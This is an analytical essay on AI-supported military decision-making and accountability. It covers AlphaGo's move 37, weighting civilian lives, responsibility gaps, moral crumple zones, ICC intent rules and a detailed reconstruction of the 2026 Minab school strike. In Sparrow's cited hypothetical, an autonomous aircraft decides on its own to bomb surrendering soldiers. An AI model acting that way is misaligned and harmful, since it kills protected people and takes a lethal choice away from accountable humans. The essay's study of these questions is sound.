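In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators, and the program estimated a one-in-10,000 chance that a human would play it. Many later saw it as the move that won the game. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military systems to have it.

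In his example, a system recommends sending a tank into a town. Commanders would normally send infantry, because tanks are vulnerable in streets. The system may have calculated that there is almost no enemy infantry in the streets and that only a tank can reach a crucial bridge in time, but the commander sees only a plan that breaks the usual rules. If she rejects it, she can defend her decision to any board of inquiry, but she may lose the battle.

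Simpson argues that a commander has a duty to follow a machine's advice, even without an explanation, if her military knows that the advice will achieve the objective better and with less risk to troops and civilians. He contrasts this with medicine, where a patient may refuse a treatment that no one can explain, and accept a worse outcome, because the risk is hers. A commander who insists on an explanation may put other people's lives at risk.

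That argument is persuasive up to a point, but it depends heavily on the word "knows". Go has fixed rules and an agreed winner, and a later version of AlphaGo learned by playing 4.9 million games against itself. Simpson himself notes that a real enemy adapts, and that nobody can find out what would have happened under the plan a commander rejected. An army may have good general evidence that a system works but still know little about how it will perform against a particular enemy at a particular time.

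A plan may also seem strange because the machine was given the wrong objective. AlphaGo would take a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a crushing one, because its developers chose to maximise the chance of winning and ignore the margin. Simpson thinks this hardly matters in Go but that similar choices could matter a great deal elsewhere. A campaign plan that maximised the chance of taking a city, and gave no weight to the city's condition afterwards, might also surprise the staff, who may be unable to tell from the plan alone whether it reflects an insight or ignores something important.

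Even when nobody can explain why a plan should work, a commander can check what it would do. She can ask whether it breaks a constraint, whether she could reverse it after an hour, and who would face the extra danger, since unusual plans tend to move risk from some soldiers to others. She can also test the predictions behind it, for instance by sending a drone to see whether the streets are empty as predicted.

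These checks may be enough for moving a tank, whose crew accepted such risks when they enlisted. Bombing a house requires more, because the people inside never accepted those risks and the commander must be able to justify the attack herself.

### Choices that people already make silently

Every commander who picks one of the three options acts on some weight for civilian lives, whether or not she writes it down. Suppose one officer chooses A on Monday and a colleague facing the same options chooses C on Tuesday. If their choices were consistent, the first valued a civilian life at no more than half a point and the second at one and a half or more. The lives of people near the target would have counted at least three times as much on Tuesday as on Monday, and without numbers the difference might go unnoticed. Experts and officers disagree about proportionality, which suggests that such gaps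 are common.

Refusing to quantify can therefore protect a bad choice from scrutiny. An officer may say that no one can put a number on a life, then approve A and accept four more deaths than under B for a small military gain. Writing out the trade-off would make that decision harder to defend, but it can also make a choice look more objective than it is, especially if the weight is stored in a settings file that the commander never sees.

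Software can show the trade-off without deciding how to weigh deaths against points. It could remove any option that is worse than another in every respect, put A, B and C side by side, and show that choosing A over B means accepting four more deaths to gain two points. The commander would then choose, and the record would show what she gave up.

Such a menu can still leave out the best answer. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. In the arms control scenarios, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which the original menu did not offer. A fixed menu can also leave out the option a tired officer would prefer, so officers need a quick way to ask for others.

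### What cannot be computed and what should not be delegated

No current system can predict how a population will feel about a foreign army in five years, or what an enemy will do after a shock that neither side has seen before. These are limits on computation, and better data and models may reduce them. An argument against military AI that rests only on these limits will weaken as models improve.

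Choosing w is different. A computer could easily do it by fitting a weight to 500 past decisions or by reading everything philosophers have written on the subject. The objection to letting it do so is that the choice determines whom a state is prepared to kill and for what purpose. People with lawful authority should make that choice because they can be asked for their reasons and removed from their posts. This objection would hold even if the computer's estimate were excellent, but it does not apply to every use of optimisation. Wood and colleagues stress that criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another. Planning fuel deliveries, for example, rarely involves judging how much different people's lives are worth.

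Human control is hardest to defend if software weighs civilian harm against military advantage better than people do. If its choices were more consistent and fewer civilians died, keeping the decision in human hands would lead to more deaths, and appeals to dignity might do little to console the families. Political leaders could respond by adopting the software's proposed weight themselves, openly and for a limited time. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that when people can specify a judgment in advance, one decision can govern many cases and power becomes more centralised. That would strengthen political control over the use of force, but a bad weight would affect every strike in the campaign. Officers would still need the freedom to hold back in cases the leaders had not foreseen.

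## Who answers for a decision made on machine advice

The case for leaving choices about civilian lives to people with lawful authority is much weaker if nobody answers for a strike that goes wrong. Machine advice makes it more likely that nobody will, because it spreads the decision among people who may never meet.

### Four kinds of responsibility

In 1999, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Intelligence officers had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address.

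The crew, the officers and the outdated databases were all causally responsible for the deaths, which means only that they contributed to them. Software can be causally responsible too. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, and it depends on what a person knew and could have done. The crew did not deserve blame because they had no reason to doubt their target.

Legal responsibility makes a person or a state liable under a rule. After a US aircrew bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the committee that reviewed NATO's campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor advised against holding the crew responsible, and against criminal charges for senior leaders, because another agency had given them wrong information. The United States paid China $28 million for the damage to the embassy. Professional responsibility comes with a post and its duties. The CIA dismissed one officer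 and reprimanded six managers, although no court had convicted them.

An officer can lose command over an accident without having done anything wrong at the time. Lukas Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship collides with another through negligence. The Navy relieves her of command anyway, because her job was to build a crew that could sail safely without her. So "the commander is responsible" may mean that the commander should lose command, deserves blame or belongs in prison, and each claim needs different evidence.

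### Sparrow's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a wrongful harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, illustrates it with an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow thinks nobody could fairly stand trial here:

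1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible for those choices either.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. So armies should not use such weapons.

The first premise rests on respect for the enemy. Sparrow argues that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and the reasons for it. He accepts that accidents happen in every war and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

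Programmers would deserve blame for negligence, but they may not have been negligent if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. A machine that learns from experience may also act in ways its programmers never encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming programmers for such acts to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Commanders are a harder case. Armies already hold an officer responsible when a shell lands off target, because he accepted that risk when he ordered the guns to fire. Sparrow thinks this is fair for weapons that are unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, holding the officer responsible means punishing him for decisions he did not control. Sparrow assumes that punishing the machine instead would require it to suffer, and he doubts that any machine will suffer in a way that people find morally compelling.

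The premise about commanders has drawn the most criticism. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Schieman, in *The Soldier’s Share*, gives the example of Captor, an American naval mine from the 1970s that launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Captor could make mistakes, but the Navy chose where and when to lay it and could keep it away from civilian shipping. Schieman concludes that a commander is responsible for using a limited weapon only where it can reasonably be expected to do no wrong.

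This reply works well for errors that a commander could foresee. If he takes every sensible precaution and the weapon still does something nobody imagined, blaming him looks unfair. But rare cases like this resemble the accidents that Sparrow's first premise allows.

### Does a human approval close the gap?

Sparrow thought that requiring a person to approve each use of force would avoid the dilemma in the short to medium term, but he noted that a version of it would remain whenever people relied crucially on decisions made by AI. His example is a fighter pilot whose display labels other aircraft as friend or foe. If the display labels a friendly aircraft as a foe and the pilot shoots it down, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, likewise describes the responsibility gap as including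 cases where a human relies on an algorithm.

Part of Sparrow's argument does not apply to decision support. A program that scores phone records has no aims of its own, so its developers cannot disown its errors as somebody else's choices. But the person who approves its output may lack the knowledge or control that would make blame fair. Simpson imagines a ship's gun that must hit 1,000 incoming drones in five seconds. The operator authorises every shot by holding down a button, but she cannot judge any of them.

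Simpson thinks a commander who receives a surprising recommendation from a well-tested system has little to go on except the system's general record. If she follows the guidance for using it, responsibility falls mainly on the people or institutions that authorised the system and regulate its use. They may not deserve blame either, provided that the risk to civilians was lower than it would have been without the system and as low as the technology allowed. Someone would then be responsible for a civilian's death, in the sense of having to answer for it, but nobody would be to blame.

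That seems right for a fault hidden inside a well-tested program. But Simpson also says the commander would escape blame, and lose any claim to praise, even for recommendations she could have thought of herself. This gives too much weight to the authorisation. An office that approved a system last year could not know that refugees would be sheltering in a particular street this morning. If the commander knew, or could easily have found out, the approval does not excuse her.

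### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that the person nearest the controls takes all the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The human operator of a complex automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident.

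The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is closer to decision support. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they stalled the plane, killing all 228 people aboard. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot was working correctly as long as it gave the pilot a specified time to take over, so by that standard only the pilots could have failed.

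If an army certifies software on the condition that a human checks every recommendation, any wrong strike counts as the checker's error, even if she had only twenty seconds and no evidence that could have exposed the mistake. Incomplete records can make this worse. If the software logs who clicked "approve" but not who lowered the alert threshold, investigators will identify the checker long before the person who made the more important decision.

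Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a faulty radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public. Elish also describes public perceptions, mostly in America, and not legal liability. Military investigators can resist those perceptions, as they did when they cleared the Patriot lieutenant who approved the shot at a British jet.

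### Why honest mistakes are rarely war crimes

Criminal liability under international law depends on what a person did and on their state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the court, but it can try their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory.

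Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. An officer who bombs a civilian's house because he believes a program's false label intends to kill the man inside, but does not intend to attack a civilian. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) conclude that his liability depends on whether relying on the software was a reasonable mistake of fact. That test may be too strict for the ICC. The statute excuses him if his mistake means he lacked the required intent or knowledge, and even a careless mistake can meet that condition. But if he was grossly careless, judges may doubt that he honestly believed the label.

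Officers who act on machine advice may still know the likely harm to civilians. In late 2023, Israel used an AI audio tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. Scharf and Bazzy write that officers approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and that it killed more than 125 civilians. Whether that harm was clearly excessive is a legal judgement, but if the warnings reached the officers who approved the strike, they could hardly claim that the software left them unaware of the risk.

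Recklessness, which falls between mistake and intention, means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason. Suppose a commander knows that 10% of the names on a list are wrong and approves 100 strikes from it. He can expect about ten to hit the wrong person, yet for each strike he can say that the target was probably a fighter. A prosecutor would have to show that accepting a 10% risk in each strike was criminal, or persuade a court to judge the strikes together.

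Recklessness would be hard to argue at the ICC. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads Article 30 of the Rome Statute as excluding it, and says the court confirmed this in its 2014 judgment against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga. The argument is easier under Additional Protocol I, which covers attacks made "wilfully", a word the Yugoslavia tribunal read as including recklessness. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) notes that the protocol's crimes also require death or serious injury, while the Rome Statute defines its crimes of unlawful attack by conduct. Some legal systems punish a failure to act only when the crime is defined by its result. An officer who leaves a faulty program running might therefore be guilty under rules modelled on the protocol but not under the Rome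 Statute.

Even a lower standard of intent would miss many cases. According to the Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, the legal scholar Marta Bo found that recklessness-like forms of intent could often be absent when people work with machines, because the machine changes how they perceive the situation. An analyst who has stopped looking for errors may never become aware of the risk. Coco's *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* distinguishes this complacency from automation bias, in which the analyst trusts the machine despite available contrary evidence. An analyst with automation bias is easier to convict if a prosecutor can prove that she saw and understood that evidence.

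Criminal law leaves most honest human errors unpunished even when no software is involved, and Kevin Jon Heller has used that point to defend autonomous weapons. Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that gaps in accountability for mistakes are not inevitable, with or without AI. In decision support, machine advice may produce more mistakes of a kind that the law already excuses, and states could decide to excuse fewer of them.

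### Command responsibility when the subordinate is software

A commander can also be guilty because of what his subordinates did. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to stop his troops' atrocities in the Philippines. Under the modern doctrine, once a subordinate has committed a crime, a court applies three tests:

1. Control: the commander had the practical ability to prevent or punish the crime.
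2. Knowledge: he knew of it, or should have known.
3. Failure to act: he did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, punish it or report it.

The wording of the knowledge test varies. Additional Protocol I covers superiors who "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a crime would occur. Schieman notes that American military law has no specific provision for prosecuting commanders on this basis, although the Pentagon's law-of-war manual recognises the doctrine.

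The tests for command responsibility work normally when people use software to commit crimes. If analysts knowingly put civilians on a strike list and their commander finds out and does nothing, he can be guilty whatever program they used. The tests are harder to apply when the software itself made the error. The legal research site Rethinking SLIC points out that command responsibility requires an underlying crime, and a machine has no guilty mind with which to commit one. The other tests fit only in part. A commander cannot punish a program. He can switch it off but usually cannot retrain it, and he may be unable to tell that it is failing.

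Scharf and Bazzy propose treating such programs as "digital subordinates". The duty to train troops would become a duty to test and update the software. The duty to prevent crimes would require monitoring the software and having a way to halt it, and the people behind it would be the ones disciplined. A commander could not protect himself by staying ignorant, because the knowledge test includes what he should have known. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of the parts they control.

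The proposal puts sensible duties on people who can reduce errors, but it is less convincing as criminal law. The control test requires the ability to stop a strike, and a developer may influence thousands of strikes without being able to stop any of them. A program's mislabelling of a house is also an error rather than a crime, so convicting a commander for failing to prevent it would amount to creating a new offence of negligent attack. Such an offence may be a good idea, but the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and forbids them to extend definitions by analogy.

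Their second proposal treats the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people who knowingly rely on it as accessories. It draws on the ICC's conviction of Katanga for contributing to a massacre by other fighters. Scharf and Bazzy read that judgment as flexible, while Justice in Conflict describes it as strict. The comparison with targeting software seems weak, because the fighters Katanga helped meant to kill civilians and he knew it. When everyone in a headquarters believes the target is a rocket store, there is no criminal purpose to assist.

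Other scholars would go further and impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Scharf and Bazzy reject this because it would punish people for serious crimes without showing that they were blameworthy, and because it would need a new treaty that states are unlikely to accept.

### The state answers without a guilty individual

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is convicted. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2022) treats state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility as separate frameworks. To establish state responsibility, a victim's government must show that the conduct is attributable to the state and breached an international obligation. The responsible state must then stop any continuing breach and make reparation, which may include compensation.

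State responsibility suits failures spread across an organisation. Suppose one office lets a map go out of date, another skips a test and a third sets a pace that leaves no time for checking. Perhaps no individual did enough wrong to deserve prosecution, but together they may have breached the duty to take feasible precautions. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) argues that the state always remains responsible because a commander authorised the weapon. For future systems that can rewrite their own rules, it suggests treating the machine's conduct like that of a state organ.

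State responsibility also has gaps. A reasonable mistake made after every feasible precaution may break no rule, so the state may owe the victim's family nothing. Victims also need a court that can hear the claim, and the evidence is usually classified. Taxpayers fund compensation, so it may do little to change the behaviour of an officer who skipped a test, though it does give the government a reason to identify that officer.

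### One strike and six people

In a hypothetical case, targeting software labels a warehouse as a rocket store because lorries arrive at night and machinery inside gives off heat. The warehouse is actually a cold store for food aid. A commander approves a strike on it that kills nine workers.

| Person | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner, who keeps the list of aid sites | The software had received no updates for three weeks | Restored the updates or warned users |
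| Developer | The model sometimes confused cold stores with rocket stores, as the manual explained | Put the warning on the screen |
| Tester | The model had mislabelled 12 of 60 cold stores | Refused to certify it for use in towns |
| Analyst | The image showed cooling units, but nobody had taught her what they meant | Asked for a day of drone footage, though she had nine minutes |
| Lawyer | The file listed no protected sites nearby, but gave no date for that check | Asked for the date |
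| Commander | He had received the tester's warning but not read it | Read it, or allowed more time for each target |

All six contributed to the deaths, and none believed the building was civilian, so the ICC would probably have nobody to convict. The state probably breached its duty to verify the target, because it held the correct information and failed to use it.

The data owner arguably deserves the most blame, for knowing about a specific fault and not sending the single message that could have made it harmless. The developer disclosed the weakness, but in a place where a hurried analyst was unlikely to look. The tester's blame depends on whether he could really have refused certification or could only advise. The analyst is the most likely to take more blame than she deserves, because her name is on the file although she had the least chance of catching the error. The lawyer missed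 an obvious question. The commander answers professionally for the whole failure, and he deserves some moral blame for the unread warning, and for the pace if he set it.

Small changes in what people knew would alter the legal result. If the data owner had told the commander that the list was out of date and the commander had ordered strikes to continue without checking, he might have been reckless. If the analyst had recognised the aid store and told the commander, and he had bombed it anyway, that would be an ordinary war crime in which the software hardly mattered. If the analyst had knowingly approved the attack under delegated authority, and the commander had learned of it the next day and done nothing, he could be guilty through command responsibility.

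### Full responsibility or shares assigned in advance

Filler thinks talk of accountability gaps excuses commanders too easily. He thinks any such gap comes from a deliberate or negligent choice by an institution, and that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is no different from firing on an unverified report. He calls the use of confidence scores and validation steps to avoid feeling responsible a "moral car wash". A commander who cannot explain when a system is reliable has not earned the authority to use it, and a system that nobody can predict well enough in a given setting should not be used there. But a commander who refuses a better tool is also responsible for harm it could have prevented.

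This position has a practical advantage because a commander who knows he will answer for everything has a reason to read the tester's warning and resist an unsafe pace. It also leaves victims with at least one person to ask for answers. Filler adds that software can improve the evidence by recording what a commander saw and which options he rejected, though he insists that such a record provides only traceability. Accountability also requires someone to answer for what the record contains.

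Holding the commander fully responsible can turn him into a crumple zone. In the warehouse case, dismissing him might satisfy the public but leave the updates broken. He also cannot inspect the training data. In *Code of War*, Bechrakis warns that outsiders have trouble verifying a company's claims of built-in safety without knowing how the system was trained or how its users might override it. Bechrakis wants international criminal law to examine these earlier decisions as well as the final act, mostly by applying existing doctrines more precisely. Spreading responsibility risks letting each person blame the next, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

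The two positions are closer than they first appear, because Filler also holds developers responsible for foreseeable flaws, operators for judging the context, and states for the rules, while commanders keep ultimate responsibility for authorising use. Professional responsibility can work this way because one person's share does not reduce another's. A ship's captain answers for the whole ship, and the officer on the bridge still answers for his steering. Blame and punishment should instead depend on what each person knew and could have done.

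Assigning shares of responsibility in advance helps only if each person has the authority to carry out their duties. In the warehouse case, the data owner had no authority to stop the software from nominating targets. If the army had given him that authority and required him to use it whenever the list of aid sites was more than a day old, he could have prevented the strike. If he had then failed to act, there would have been little doubt about who should answer for it.

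## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in south-eastern Iran. The strike came during the school day and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A US intelligence analyst had noticed years earlier that the building was a school, but much as in the invented warehouse case, the people who approved the strike appear never to have seen that information.

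The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, and by early December the Pentagon had not published its investigation. Much of what is known about the decision therefore comes from unnamed officials, and there is the least evidence about what the Maven Smart System did.

### The attack and the dead

The Associated Press (AP) traced the morning's events in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, which The Philadelphia Inquirer printed. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40. When the news reached Minab, teachers phoned parents to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father fetched his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions about ten minutes later. He had offered two younger relatives a lift, but they said their own father was on his way. The provincial governor said the strike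 happened at 10:45, according to Amnesty International (2026).

The munitions hit at least five buildings in a walled compound that the school shared with a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. AP could not verify how many hit the school. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from Just Security in March, counts three missiles. It says the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first missile, and the second hit that room.

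Video and photographs, independent of the accounts of unnamed officials, indicate that the missiles were American. The investigative group Bellingcat established that a video showed a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base that day. Munitions experts found that photographed fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks.

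Counting the dead was harder because Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out, and families feared punishment for speaking to them. An early article, the New Lines Institute's *The Legal Implications of Targeting a Girls’ Elementary School in Iran*, gives the highest figure, at least 175. In June, Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) put the toll at more than 150. A UN fact-finding mission later reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

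| Who gave the figure | When | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, through a Minab resident | 28 February | At least 108, probably an undercount |
| Iranian state media | 1 March, then soon after | About 150, then 168 |
| New Lines Institute | Early in the war | At least 175 |
| Amnesty International USA | June | More than 150, including 120 children |
| Airwars | Summer | 157 to 168 |
| UN fact-finding mission | September | 157 |

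Airwars' count is the most useful because its researchers spent months identifying 157 of the dead by name. Those identified included 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 26 school staff. Five were parents who each also lost at least one child.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base. Just Security describes other changes visible from above: the watchtowers were gone, the building had three public entrances, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. According to Gizmodo, a Washington Post journalist noted that the school's murals had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years.

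Public accounts of what happened inside the US military come mostly from unnamed sources, but they broadly agree. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the main target database, still labelled the building as part of the base. It passed that label to Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, where officers reportedly used it to create the strike coordinates without checking it against current images.

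The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst recorded the changes at the site in 2019, using a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. A US official similarly told AP that the people who developed the target did not know it was a school.

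The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, although a government watchdog pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In the mid-2010s, some American target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

The label was therefore wrong by 2016, a year before the Pentagon began Project Maven. AI did not create the original error, but the dates do not show whether it contributed to the failure to correct it before the strike.

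### How the official account changed

President Trump first blamed Iran. By 11 March, The New York Times and The Washington Post had reported that a preliminary military inquiry pointed to the United States. The Post's report, printed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. One source told CNN that officials knew within days how the mistake happened and that it was "obviously old info", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

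A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. They said the compound had probably come from a list that Central Command had compiled over decades, while the AI tools mostly helped to identify unknown or moving targets. They largely inferred this from how the military normally picks fixed targets, and did not claim to know what Maven had shown anyone about the compound.

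Bloomberg later reported, according to EconoTimes, that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. The inquiry remains unpublished, and the role of AI is unresolved.

The government's public position became vaguer over the same months. In the summer Trump said, "I don't think it was us", and added that he had not read the Pentagon's report. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had delayed a review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. That month, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*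 (Stewart and Ali, 2026) described growing pressure from Congress. In October, Bloomberg reported that the investigation had been nearly finished for months but advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were holding it until after the November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the August 2021 Kabul drone strike in less than a month.

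### Was there a recommendation, and could anyone refuse it?

If Bloomberg is right, Maven proposed a target, which is a recommendation in the full sense. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not independently select or remove targets. Both statements can be true, because the software could have proposed a building that was already in the official database and an officer could then have approved it. But nobody has published what Maven did in this case. It may have ranked an existing target highly, matched it with a weapon or only displayed it.

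The target list may have mattered more than the recommendation. A site already on a list for a planned attack tends to stay there unless somebody finds a reason to remove it. The building's entry therefore worked much like a default, as it would have on a paper list.

The approving officer had the authority to refuse the strike but probably saw no reason to, because the file apparently described a naval base, which is a lawful target. Just Security points out that a lawyer reviewing a file based on the old label would not have found the error either. By Horowitz and Scharre's standard, the approval lacked meaningful human control because the officer did not have enough correct information about the target to ensure that the attack was lawful.

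The officer was in one respect better placed than an analyst checking a name generated by Lavender, because a recent photograph could have shown the sports field and the entrances. An officer who asked for one could have stopped the strike within minutes.

Calling this automation bias would be premature, because people had written the label and an officer who trusted it was relying on a colleague's old work. It would look more like automation bias if Maven had shown the label without its date, next to fresh imagery and a high ranking. Just Security warns that software may have "laundered" the old error in this way, giving it a false look of confidence, but no public evidence shows that this happened.

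### The checks that could have caught it

Several routine checks could have revealed the school, but it is unclear how many of them anyone carried out.

| Check | What is known |
|---|---|
| Correct the official record after the 2019 note | Nobody did |
| Put the school on the no-strike list | The list was out of date, according to a former Pentagon official |
| Ask intelligence agencies to vet the target | Optional, and unclear whether Central Command asked |
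| Review the target 24 to 48 hours beforehand | Normal practice, but no reviewer stopped the strike |
| Have software compare old and new images | Unclear whether anyone asked |
| Look again between missiles | Unknown |

The former official is Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024. He told AP that Hegseth's cuts had stopped the centre's work on updating no-strike lists. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign.

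The image comparison seems to have come too late in the process. In Albergotti's account, a reviewer who noticed an anomaly would normally ask for software to compare satellite images over time. But without that comparison, someone who had only outdated information would have had little reason to suspect anything. The check best able to reveal the change therefore depended on someone already suspecting it. Running the comparison on every fixed target would avoid this.

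CNN reported that analysts had been unable to update all the information before the strikes began. Lack of time is a weak excuse, because the building had stood there for years and the attackers chose the date. If an analyst needed 15 minutes to compare two images of a site and search for it online, checking 1,000 sites would take 250 hours, or just over three eight-hour shifts for ten analysts. The real work might take several times as long, since many sites are harder to interpret than a school with a painted playground, but it still looks manageable before a planned war. If the staff ran out of time, they could have held back any target near homes until someone had checked it.

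Jack Shanahan, the retired general who directed Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also described targeting as a career that had declined from neglect during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to do it.

### What lawyers have concluded

Most legal assessments agree that the military should have checked the building. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded in March that the military's use of outdated intelligence showed it had failed to take all feasible precautions. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile the use of data years out of date with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. It treats the failure to verify as a separate breach from hitting a civilian building. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on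 the Minab school in Iran* adds that nothing suggests anyone was using the school for military purposes.

According to Just Security, a war crimes prosecution under the Rome Statute is unlikely to succeed if nobody involved knew about the school, because the statute requires intent and knowledge. It suggests instead using the US military's law against dereliction of duty, which covers service members who negligently fail to do their jobs. Prosecutors would still have to connect the failure to a particular person, and several offices seem to have contributed to it.

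In September the UN mission went further, rejecting the possibility that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident and concluding that US forces had targeted the school building itself. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's finding of reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack". US forces could have targeted the building without knowing it was a school, and the mission based its finding on a reckless failure to verify the target (Rona, 2026, *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*).

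Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case, and Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) is also critical. One difficulty is that an indiscriminate attack is usually not directed at a specific military objective, whereas planners here seem to have chosen a particular building because they thought it was one. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply.

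In November, the international law scholars Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) returned to the case in two papers. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* examines whether the available evidence shows a violation of humanitarian law. *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, published a day later, addresses American accountability.

New facts could change these assessments. If someone who approved the strike had read the 2019 note, the claim of an honest mistake would fail. If a senior officer knew that many entries were out of date and ordered the strikes anyway, the case for finding recklessness would be stronger. The interval between the missiles also matters, and Just Security says investigators should establish whether anyone knew the result of the first strike before releasing the second and third, or whether the launches were set in advance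 with no human reassessment.

### Old error or lost checks?

One reading is that the strike would have happened without AI. A Guard naval base 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz was an obvious target for the first day of the war, and the label was wrong before Maven existed. American forces had previously bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated map. Staff had years to correct the Minab entry and did not, so a slow process does not guarantee careful checking.

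Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human reviewers and an internet search would have turned up the school. But the military was already using Maven, and if Maven recommended the site, it recommended a building that a web search would have ruled out. The argument that AI could have caught the error is therefore a criticism of how the military used AI.

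The rival explanation is that speed and integration removed the steps that would have caught the error. With 1,000 targets to prepare, staff may have trusted entries they would otherwise have checked. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the Iran campaign had largely worked as programmed but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Cuts to civilian protection staff would have made this worse. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. A former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing was a natural result of such changes.

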